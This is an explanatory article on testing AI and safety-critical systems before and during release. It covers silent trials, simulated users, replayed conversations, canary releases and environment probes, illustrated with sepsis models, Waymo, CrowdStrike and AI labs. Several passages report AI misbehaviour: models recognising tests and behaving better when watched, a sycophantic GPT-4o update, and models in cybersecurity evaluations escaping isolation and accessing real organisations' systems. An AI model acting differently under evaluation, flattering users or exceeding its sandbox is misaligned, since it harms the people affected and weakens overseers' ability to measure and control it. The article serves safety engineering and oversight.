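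Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. If so, the model was built on the assumption that billing codes show who has sepsis and when it began, and more test data with the same codes would not have revealed the problem.

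Some other hospitals also had poor results, but not all did. The meta-analysis combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients and got an average AUC of 0.65, but results differed so much between hospitals that a hospital could not have predicted its own from the average. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

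Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version is trained on local data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Results still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were still false.

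A model with a good AUC can still raise more false alerts than correct ones, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. A model that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the others raises 56 correct alerts and about 140 false ones.

### Shadow running

A hospital can make this check before anyone relies on the model. In shadow running, which medical researchers call a silent trial, engineers connect the model to the live data and hide its outputs from the staff. They store each output with the inputs as they were at that moment. Once they know what happened to the patients, they compare the model's performance and inputs with those from development.

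Storing the inputs as the system receives them is important because people may fill in gaps later. In a silent trial of the triage software, the engineers would see that on crowded nights the blood pressure was often missing when the software calculated the rank.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) describe a model that predicts whether swelling in an infant's kidney comes from an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial, where no infant's treatment depended on its predictions. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

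It is hard to say how often performance falls this far. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers groups that had introduced models to predict when hospital patients would deteriorate. Of these groups, 71% reported silent or other prospective evaluations, which lasted from two weeks to ten months, but only two groups measured their model in the same way before and after introducing it.

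Practice varies just as much in the wider field. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found no clear guidelines and huge differences in how people ran the trials and measured success, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international group, Project CANAIRI, is now writing guidance, and mivision reports that its leader would like silent trials to become mandatory.

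### Simulated users

Developers often test customer-service agents by having a second language model play the customer. The best-known benchmark of this kind is τ-bench, in which the agent has to follow a company's rules and use its tools for tasks such as changing a booking or processing a return.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike and were more cooperative than the people. They offered more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. The models tested as judges also often rated the agent higher than people did.

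Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with human participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, the simulated customers made the agent look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. They were worst at standing in for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

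Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If an agent's simulated score is 10 points too low on hard tasks and 10 points too high on moderate ones, its average over an equal mix of the two will be correct. The average will be wrong if real customers bring more of one kind than the other.

Some faults in a simulated user hardly affect the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a customer who states a phone number before the agent has asked for it. The agent completes the task, but the test no longer shows whether it would have asked. Developers therefore need to check the simulated user's side of the conversation separately.

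Ranking agents may be easier. *MirrorBench* (2026) mentions earlier work in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did, but only for mathematics tutoring and document writing.

### Replaying real conversations

A company that already has users can test a new model on their past conversations instead of inventing users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off before one of the model's replies. The new model writes that reply, and a grading system checks it for misbehaviour. The researchers use the results to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and to estimate how often known kinds will occur after release.

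OpenAI then compared these estimates with what happened in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a post by the researchers, reports the results for GPT-5.4. Among the categories of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The company was assessing its own method, and predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is easier than predicting the rate itself. Still, this is direct evidence from deployed language models that one kind of test predicts real behaviour better than another.

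For the predictions to hold, the old conversations have to resemble future ones. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data, and these people may ask for different things from those who refuse. Outside researchers don't have this data, so OpenAI also tried about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, which predicted its production rates less precisely. Even recent conversations can't show what people will ask of a new feature.

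Measuring rare misbehaviour also requires a very large sample. If a model does something dangerous in one reply out of 100,000, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 replayed conversations contain no example of it. The grading system must recognise any example that does occur.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a robot arm or a sepsis model, a language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and may behave better because of it. OpenAI says this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

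When models recognise tests and behave better in them, test results can misstate both how often each model misbehaves and which model is safer. Suppose two models never misbehave when they recognise a test, and otherwise behave as they do in real conversations. Model A misbehaves in 5% of real conversations and recognises 90% of tests, so it misbehaves in 0.5% of tests. Model B misbehaves in 2% of real conversations and recognises 20% of tests, so it misbehaves in 1.6% of tests. A appears about three times as safe as B in testing, although it misbehaves more than twice as often in real conversations.

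According to AlgeriaTech, a news site, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recognised traditional safety tests as tests nearly 100% of the time. Replayed conversations give far fewer clues because real people wrote the users' side, and according to the researchers' post, they were much closer to real traffic on measures of test recognition. Longterm Wiki gives a similar account of OpenAI's earlier production evaluations, from December 2025. Those evaluations also uncovered "calculator hacking", a problem in GPT-5.1 caused by a fault in its training.

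The same wiki summarises an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it treat conversations as real. The share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This suggests that the model had misbehaved less because it recognised the tests, though the alteration itself could also have caused misbehaviour.

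### Outputs that change nothing

Shadow running is safe because nobody acts on the system's outputs, but for the same reason it can't reveal errors that the system causes by changing its surroundings. Suppose a driving program runs in the background while a person drives, and each second it would steer 5 centimetres too far to the left. The driver keeps the car in the centre, so the engineers never record an error of more than 5 centimetres. If the program were in control, the car would be half a metre off centre after ten seconds.

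People also react to a system's outputs. In a silent trial of the triage software, nurses would see no ranks on the screen, so they would keep watching the waiting patients. They could only stop watching because of the ranks, as the ward manager fears, once the ranks were visible. Patients with chest pain would also still see the cardiac team at once, so the trial would not show what happens if the software makes them wait. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a step before randomised trials, which measure whether patients do better when staff use the model.

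Replayed conversations have the same limit. The new model writes one reply, but the user never sees it and so can't believe it, argue with it or act on it. For an agent that uses tools, the problem begins with the first action that changes something. If the coding agent tries to delete a file in shadow running, its developers can stop the run there or invent the tool's response, which means relying on a simulator again. If 20 of these agents run in the background, their approval requests never reach the on-call engineer, so nobody would notice that there are too many for one person to answer.

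## Gradual release: what it catches and what it misses

Gradual release can reveal problems that shadow running misses, because the system's outputs take effect, though only for a few users at first. If something goes wrong, few people are affected, and the engineers can withdraw the system before it reaches everyone else. Software companies call this a canary release, after the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of toxic gas.

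### Comparing two groups

Suppose the makers of a coding agent have a new version, and their customers send a million requests a day. They give the new version to a random 1% of customers, the canary group. Another random 1% form the control group and keep the old version. The control group lets the engineers separate the effects of the new version from those of anything else that happens that day. If the code repository is slow on Tuesday, both groups have more failures, so the engineers won't blame the new version. The control group should run on freshly started servers, as the canary group does, because a server that has been running for weeks has often-used data in memory and may answer faster for that reason alone.

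The engineers choose their measurements and limits before the release, so that nobody can explain away a bad result. Suppose 150 of the canary group's 10,000 requests fail on the first day, compared with 100 of the control group's 10,000. If the versions were equally good and the requests independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 700 comparisons. The release software therefore switches the canary group back to the old version (an automatic rollback). If the new version stays within every limit, it goes to 5% of customers, then 25%, then all of them. Each stage must run for a minimum time and handle a minimum number of requests.

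Rapoport described an automated system of this kind at Netflix in 2014. A later tool, Kayenta, compares measurements that the user chooses, such as error rates and memory use, and combines them into one score. According to SiliconANGLE (2018), engineers had until then usually checked logs and graphs by hand, which led to many mistakes. Automatic comparison can also raise false alarms. With 20 independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of harmless releases would trigger at least one.

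A rollback restores the old software but doesn't undo what the new version did. If the agent deleted a customer's files on Monday, rolling back on Tuesday won't restore them, so the engineers also need backups and a list of the actions the new version took.

### What a failure-free pilot shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

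p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the engineers can rule out failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 trials produce no failures. It takes about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

Seeing a fault once is enough only if it is easy to recognise, such as a crash that never happened before. Many faults look like ordinary errors. If 1% of requests fail anyway and the new version raises this to 1.01%, engineers need about 16 million requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

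More users can't always make up for a short pilot. Some conditions, such as a citywide power cut or the last day of the tax year, affect everyone at once. If a condition has a 1 in 365 chance of occurring on any given day, independently of other days, a 30-day pilot has a 92% chance of missing it, however many users it has. The pilot would have to run for about three years to have a 95% chance of encountering the condition. The sample size for such conditions is the number of days or cities, rather than the number of requests.

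Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the equivalent distance without an injury is only 3.9 million miles. A company can therefore have strong evidence about injuries long before it has equally strong evidence about deaths.

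The formula uses no information other than the trials, which makes gradual release seem hopeless for rare accidents. But engineers normally have some reason to expect a system to be safe, or they wouldn't release it. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) calculates what they can claim when they combine such a reason with early experience. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which makes the least favourable assumption about everything the engineers don't know.

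In a simple version, the engineers have a confidence θ, based on design and testing, that the system contains no fault that could cause an accident. Otherwise, it has some unknown accident probability p per trip. After n trips without an accident, the probability that the next m trips are also free of accidents is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

A conservative estimate uses the value of p that makes this probability as low as possible. That value lies between the extremes, because with a very high p an accident would almost certainly have happened by now, and with a very low p one probably won't happen soon.

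With θ = 0.9, the engineers can be at least 97.4% confident that the next n trips will pass without an accident. For the next 10n trips, the figure falls to 92.7%. If they relied only on the trips and considered every value of p equally likely, their confidence for the next n trips would be only about 50%. The calculation therefore supports the usual practice of widening a release in steps proportional to the experience so far.

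The result depends on the 90% figure, which needs its own justification, and on future trips being like past ones. Bishop and colleagues can prove that early safe operation justifies confidence under the same conditions, but a wider release often changes those conditions.

### Tracing a fault to its release

In a large computing service, noticing a problem is often easier than finding the change that caused it. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has many rollouts in progress at any time. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that monitors signs of faults across the service and compares them with the times and places of all current rollouts.

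Suppose 40 machines fail in one hour. Rollout A has reached 5% of all machines, including 38 of the 40 that failed, and rollout B has reached 30%, including 12 of the 40. If the failures were unrelated to either rollout, about 2 of the failed machines would have received A and 12 would have received B. The program therefore flags A as the suspected cause, then checks whether the damage is serious enough to stop that rollout.

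Gandalf had been running in Azure for more than 18 months when Li and colleagues reported these results:

| Type of software | Precision (share of alarms that were right) | Recall (share of bad rollouts caught) |
|---|---|---|
| Data plane, which runs customers' programs | 92.4% | 100% |
| Control plane, which manages the machines | 94.9% | 99.8% |

These are among the best published figures for a release system, though they come from conventional software and mostly from Microsoft's own staff. The recall figures may be too high, because they leave out bad rollouts that nobody discovered. For the data plane, the 100% means that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage in Azure Compute.

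Gandalf is also only one of several checks. Microsoft lists a test before release, rules for the order of deployment, and a local monitor for each service. A local monitor can miss a broken assumption between services. For example, an upstream service may keep running normally after it changes the format of its answers, while a downstream service that expected the old format fails. A monitor that covers both services can connect the failure to the change.

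### An update that went to everyone

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers around the world, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The update was a configuration file for its Falcon software, which looks for signs of attack from inside the operating system. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of detection rule defined 21 input fields, but the code that ran the rules supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the twenty-first field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules did check that field, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist and the computer crashed.

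CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type of rule in March and released several rules of that type without trouble, which its engineers treated as evidence that further rules would work too. The program that validated the new file was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values, so it passed the file. That assumption about an interface in the low-level environment was false, and the stress test and earlier rules had succeeded only because they did not use the part that was wrong.

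A canary release to just ten computers would have caught this fault, because affected computers crashed as soon as they processed the file. CrowdStrike released its main software in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind. But it treated detection rules as data rather than code and sent them to everyone at once, because new attacks spread quickly. Withdrawing the file after 78 minutes protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many that had already crashed could no longer start properly and download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages too.

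For AI systems, a change to the system prompt, a tool description or a safety filter should also count as a release, because it can break an assumption as thoroughly as a new model can. A company may test a new model for weeks, then make one of these changes for all users in one afternoon.

### A canary that users liked

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubtful ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after launch.

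According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward and other changes together weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small test suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because of users' positive response.

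The wrong assumption was that users' approval shows whether an answer is good for them. A larger test would not have corrected it. Suppose users approve of 65% of the old model's answers and 70% of the flattering one's. With 1,000 answers from each, the engineers are fairly sure that users prefer the new model, and with 100,000 they are almost certain, but the new model is still worse for users. A canary group reveals harm only if somebody measures that harm or takes an unexplained complaint seriously. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over such concerns even if the test with users looks good.

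### Three faults at the same time

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate faults in the software and servers that run the models, rather than to any change in the models themselves.

The earliest fault broke an assumption about routing. From 5 August, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones tended to go to the same kind, so some people got many bad answers while others saw none.

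A wrong server setting on 25 August sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (pieces of text) that made no sense in context, so a few Thai characters could appear in the middle of an English answer. At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the processors. The code was supposed to find the most probable tokens quickly, but it sometimes left out the most probable one. The developers had assumed that the compiler would translate this operation correctly, which few teams would think to write down.

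Anthropic's canary groups, benchmarks and spot checks didn't reveal the three faults. The evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token early in an answer may not change the result. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware platforms. Some users reported a decline and others didn't, which looked like ordinary variation.

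The first fault was hard to see in averages partly because it affected few requests. Suppose a misrouted request succeeds 60% of the time instead of 90%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall success rate falls by only 0.24 percentage points, and detecting that drop takes about 250,000 scored requests in each group. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take about 30 requests from each, but an engineer would only think to do that if they already suspected the routing. Anthropic has since begun running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, where they can reveal routing errors that a test of the model alone would miss.

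### A blackout across the whole fleet

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, expanded slowly over many years, from a public service in Phoenix in 2020 to several more cities. By late 2025 it had more than 2,500 vehicles. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on, blocking other traffic and sometimes one another.

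The cars were designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars sometimes asked a human to confirm their choice before proceeding, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed and some answers came late. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. As the jams grew, Waymo suspended the service in the area and told the cars to pull over.

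Waymo hasn't said how many requests the cars made or how many its staff could answer, but a hypothetical example shows how such a backlog can arise. Suppose each car meets 20 dark signals an hour and asks for confirmation at 5% of them, or one request an hour, and the staff can answer 600 requests an hour. They can easily handle a pilot with 100 cars, which produces 100 requests an hour, but a fleet of 1,000 cars produces 1,000, so the backlog grows by 400 requests every hour.

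In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random. If r requests arrive per hour and the staff can answer c per hour, the average time from a request to its answer is 1/(c − r) hours. The formula works only while r is smaller than c.

| Cars | Requests per hour | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 7 seconds |
| 300 | 300 | 12 seconds |
| 500 | 500 | 36 seconds |
| 590 | 590 | 6 minutes |
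| 1,000 | 1,000 | Rises by 40 minutes every hour |

Even if a real blackout occurred during the pilot, the company would see a delay of 7 seconds and conclude that its procedure works. At 500 cars, the delay would still be only 36 seconds. With 1,000 cars, 400 more requests arrive each hour than the staff can answer, so after two hours 800 cars are waiting and a car that makes a new request waits 80 minutes for an answer. The formula leaves out that a waiting car makes no further requests and that it stands in the road and delays others.

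A control group wouldn't help either. If half the fleet ran the new software and half the old, both halves would send their requests to the same staff and sit in the same jams. Both would do equally badly, and the new version would pass. Canary releases are designed to detect the effect of a change in the system, so they cancel out anything in the environment that affects both groups.

A pilot can reveal the problem if the engineers scale down the shared resource along with the fleet. With 100 cars, they would allow the staff to answer only 60 requests an hour, and a blackout would produce a backlog of 40 in the first hour. They can also test this without a blackout by sending the staff 1,000 practice requests an hour and measuring the delay. This is fault injection applied to an organisation, and someone must first have listed the staff's capacity as an environment assumption.

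Outside experts drew similar conclusions. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have. He also points out that the cars could not have received any help if the power cut had disabled wireless communications. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, the engineers Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings argue that companies should need further permits when their fleets exceed a certain size. That would treat growth itself as a change that needs testing. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

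### Floods and road works

Two recalls in 2026 concern conditions that Waymo's cars met only after years of public operation. On 20 April an empty car came to a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the incident in San Antonio, during severe weather. Since the sensors had detected the water, the error was treating lower speed as a sufficient response.

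Waymo reacted the same day by narrowing its operational design domain. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and a permanent software remedy was still in development when the company filed its report in May. A company that owns and controls its fleet can restrict it this quickly. But the restriction also means the cars encounter less of the flooding that the engineers need to learn about, so they have to test the remedy on closed tracks or in simulation.

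The other recall concerned freeways, where Waymo had expanded its service the year before, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. They had failed to recognise the zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

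The measures taken after Phoenix had dealt with one way into a construction zone and left another open. Seven such events in a day also show that the cars in a fleet are not independent trials, because they share software and a situation that misleads one car will probably mislead the next one that meets it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software of 3,871 vehicles on 16 June, and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

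Crash counts gave little warning of this fault. A Tucson news article, *Data*, reports that federal records showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction. Crash counts also gave little warning of the fault behind an earlier recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's warning lights were still flashing. A company that expands its service whenever the crash rate stays low will miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused a crash, so it also has to count near misses and broken rules.

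### What the crash rates show

Despite the recalls, Waymo's overall record is good. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58.

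The distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths. *Data* reports one from September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and was struck by another vehicle. The count includes every crash, whoever caused it. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes.

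The totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo defends this as normal practice in road safety research, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. It uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is ready. Recent versions account for most of the miles, but a fault introduced last month would hardly change an average over several years. The comparison covers only surface streets, not the freeway service that Waymo had to restrict.

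Independent researchers found a smaller effect in the same direction. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. The rules at the time made companies report even tiny collisions that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' vehicles and judged which of them a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

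The average covers large differences between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo's cars a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash and different years, and use different human drivers for comparison. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, while the IIHS comparison uses the whole urban region, including Oakland. Waymo's method is closer to a like-for-like comparison if its adjustments are right, but the IIHS method is simpler for outsiders to check.

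Part of the advantage may come from the cars rather than their driving. Almost half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the comparison sets new cars with expensive sensors against ordinary traffic that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so it mainly shows the effect of automatic emergency braking. Waymo responds with a study of insurance claims, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven models. That study addresses the objection about old cars, although Waymo took part in it.

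Koopman argues, also according to Infobae, that aggregate safety figures can be used as public relations and to play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The December blackout is an example, since cars stopped at a junction may harm a city without hitting anything. Teoh and colleagues add that their result may not hold in new places or for other companies, and that having a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a service safe. They want regulators to require every company to report its mileage by month, place and type of operation. Outsiders could then compare each stage of an expansion with the one before it, instead of waiting years for an average to change.

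## Checking the assumptions before each run and during operation

Engineers can often test an assumption directly instead of relying on crash rates and complaints, which reveal that it is false only after it has affected people. They turn an entry from the assumption list into a check on the live environment and decide in advance what will happen if the check fails. For example, the hypothetical coding agent doesn't start if its container can reach an outside address.

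When a check fails, the system can stop, fall back on a simpler way of working, narrow its operational design domain, or call a person. Waymo narrowed its cars' domain by keeping them off faster roads when flooding was likely. Before a run, stopping is nearly always the best choice because nothing depends on the system yet.

### Trying what should be impossible

Many environment assumptions are claims that something can't happen, for example that a machine can't reach the internet or that an agent's password can't be used to change customer data. An environment probe attempts the forbidden action in a harmless form. To test whether a machine can reach the internet, it might request a blank page from an outside server that the engineers own.

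A request can fail because the machine is isolated or because the outside server is down. The engineers therefore send the same request from a connected machine at the same time. The run may start only if the request fails from the test machine and succeeds from the connected one. Any other result, including a crash of the probe, blocks the run.

The probe has to run with the agent's own permissions on every machine the agent can use, because neighbouring machines may have different network rules. It also has to try each route separately. A firewall may block direct connections but let name lookups through, and a package store the agent is allowed to use may pass requests on to the internet.

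Comparing configurations takes less effort than probing and covers more settings. A program calculates a short number, called a hash, from a machine's settings and compares it with the hash of an approved version. This detects changes to settings that nobody thought to probe. But if the approved version contains a mistake, every machine with the same mistake passes. A machine can also pass when its settings file contains a rule that it never loaded. Engineers therefore need both probes and configuration comparison.

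Some assumptions take too long to test before every run. One assumption on the coding agent's list is that an engineer answers within 15 minutes, and confirming it takes about a week of records. The review of such an assumption therefore has an expiry date, after which the launch software will not start the agent until somebody repeats the review.

### The evaluation incidents of 2026

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic measures how well they can attack computer systems. In a typical exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of text in a fictional company's network. Irregular, a security company, built some of these networks. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the machines did.

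Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about it until Anthropic searched its old records. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment prompted the search. Anthropic began it on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which a model had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the access.

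Several design decisions depended on the same false statement. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that normally block attacks, which is safe only if the exercise is sealed. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

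A probe would have been far more likely to reveal the open connection than a review of the results. If the connection was open in every run of an affected exercise, a probe would have found it on the first run. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says, however, that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a person who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts has a 99% chance of finding no incidents. A ten-second probe before each of the 141,006 runs would have taken about 390 hours of machine time, while a single run with an incident lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

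In September, Anthropic reported that its first review, which used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Some machines had been open to the internet for about six months before anyone noticed. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, had already criticised a delay of roughly three months in a letter, and argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents.

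The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it would find unknown ones. If it had only a 47% chance of detecting each incident, independently of the others, it would find all four about once in 20 attempts. The search could also have missed less serious cases. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a later report in which Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions during evaluations. Anthropic has stopped running some of the public evaluations involved, moved others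 offline, and rebuilt others so that their tasks don't reach live websites.

Other developers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reported that a misconfiguration had let its models reach the internet during an exercise with Irregular. Meta disclosed a similar case, and Willison (2026) notes that Google has confirmed one from May. These companies all used the same testing partner, so the fact that several careful customers relied on its machines was not evidence that the machines were isolated.

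### What the testing company changed

In one exercise, the invented company had the same name as a real internet domain. Irregular says it normally checks for such matches but missed this one through human oversight, and that the real domain was not widely known. Because people register new domains all the time, it now plans to revalidate each exercise before every run.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that Irregular gives three different explanations: it made a mistake, it couldn't reasonably have known, or the domain was registered later. He says revalidation directly addresses only the last. He also criticises Irregular for giving no dates or named owners for the repairs, and no criteria outsiders could use to verify them. Irregular didn't say how many incidents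 there were in total. Woodward's objection to revalidation is a good one, although a second check could also catch an older domain if it searches more thoroughly than the first.

Engineers could remove this assumption by using domain names ending in ".test". Internet standards reserve these names for testing, so no real company can own one. But a model may recognise such a name as part of a test and behave differently.

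Irregular also explains why the logs of these exercises are hard to monitor. The model has permission to attack the simulated network, so ordinary alarms go off constantly. Customers usually want results from thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to read logs by hand. But this mainly affects monitors that judge whether an action looks like an attack. In an exercise without internet access, any traffic to an outside address is a violation, whatever it contains.

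Monitoring traffic can work even when a test allows some outside access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access in an evaluation that began on 25 July. According to OpenAI, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Three days is a long time for an automated agent, but much shorter than the six months in the other case.

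Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. This makes the assumption easier to check but the tests less realistic. Irregular had argued that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet.

Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent often looks elsewhere when its intended target is offline. They should write limits as instructions. If somebody leaves a connection open, "You should not access the internet" is still a valid instruction, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and can lead a model to misinterpret everything it finds through that connection.

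An ordinary probe tests only the routes its authors know. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw, which a simple connection test would probably have missed. Anthropic therefore also wants partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the isolation. This should happen under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second isolated environment.

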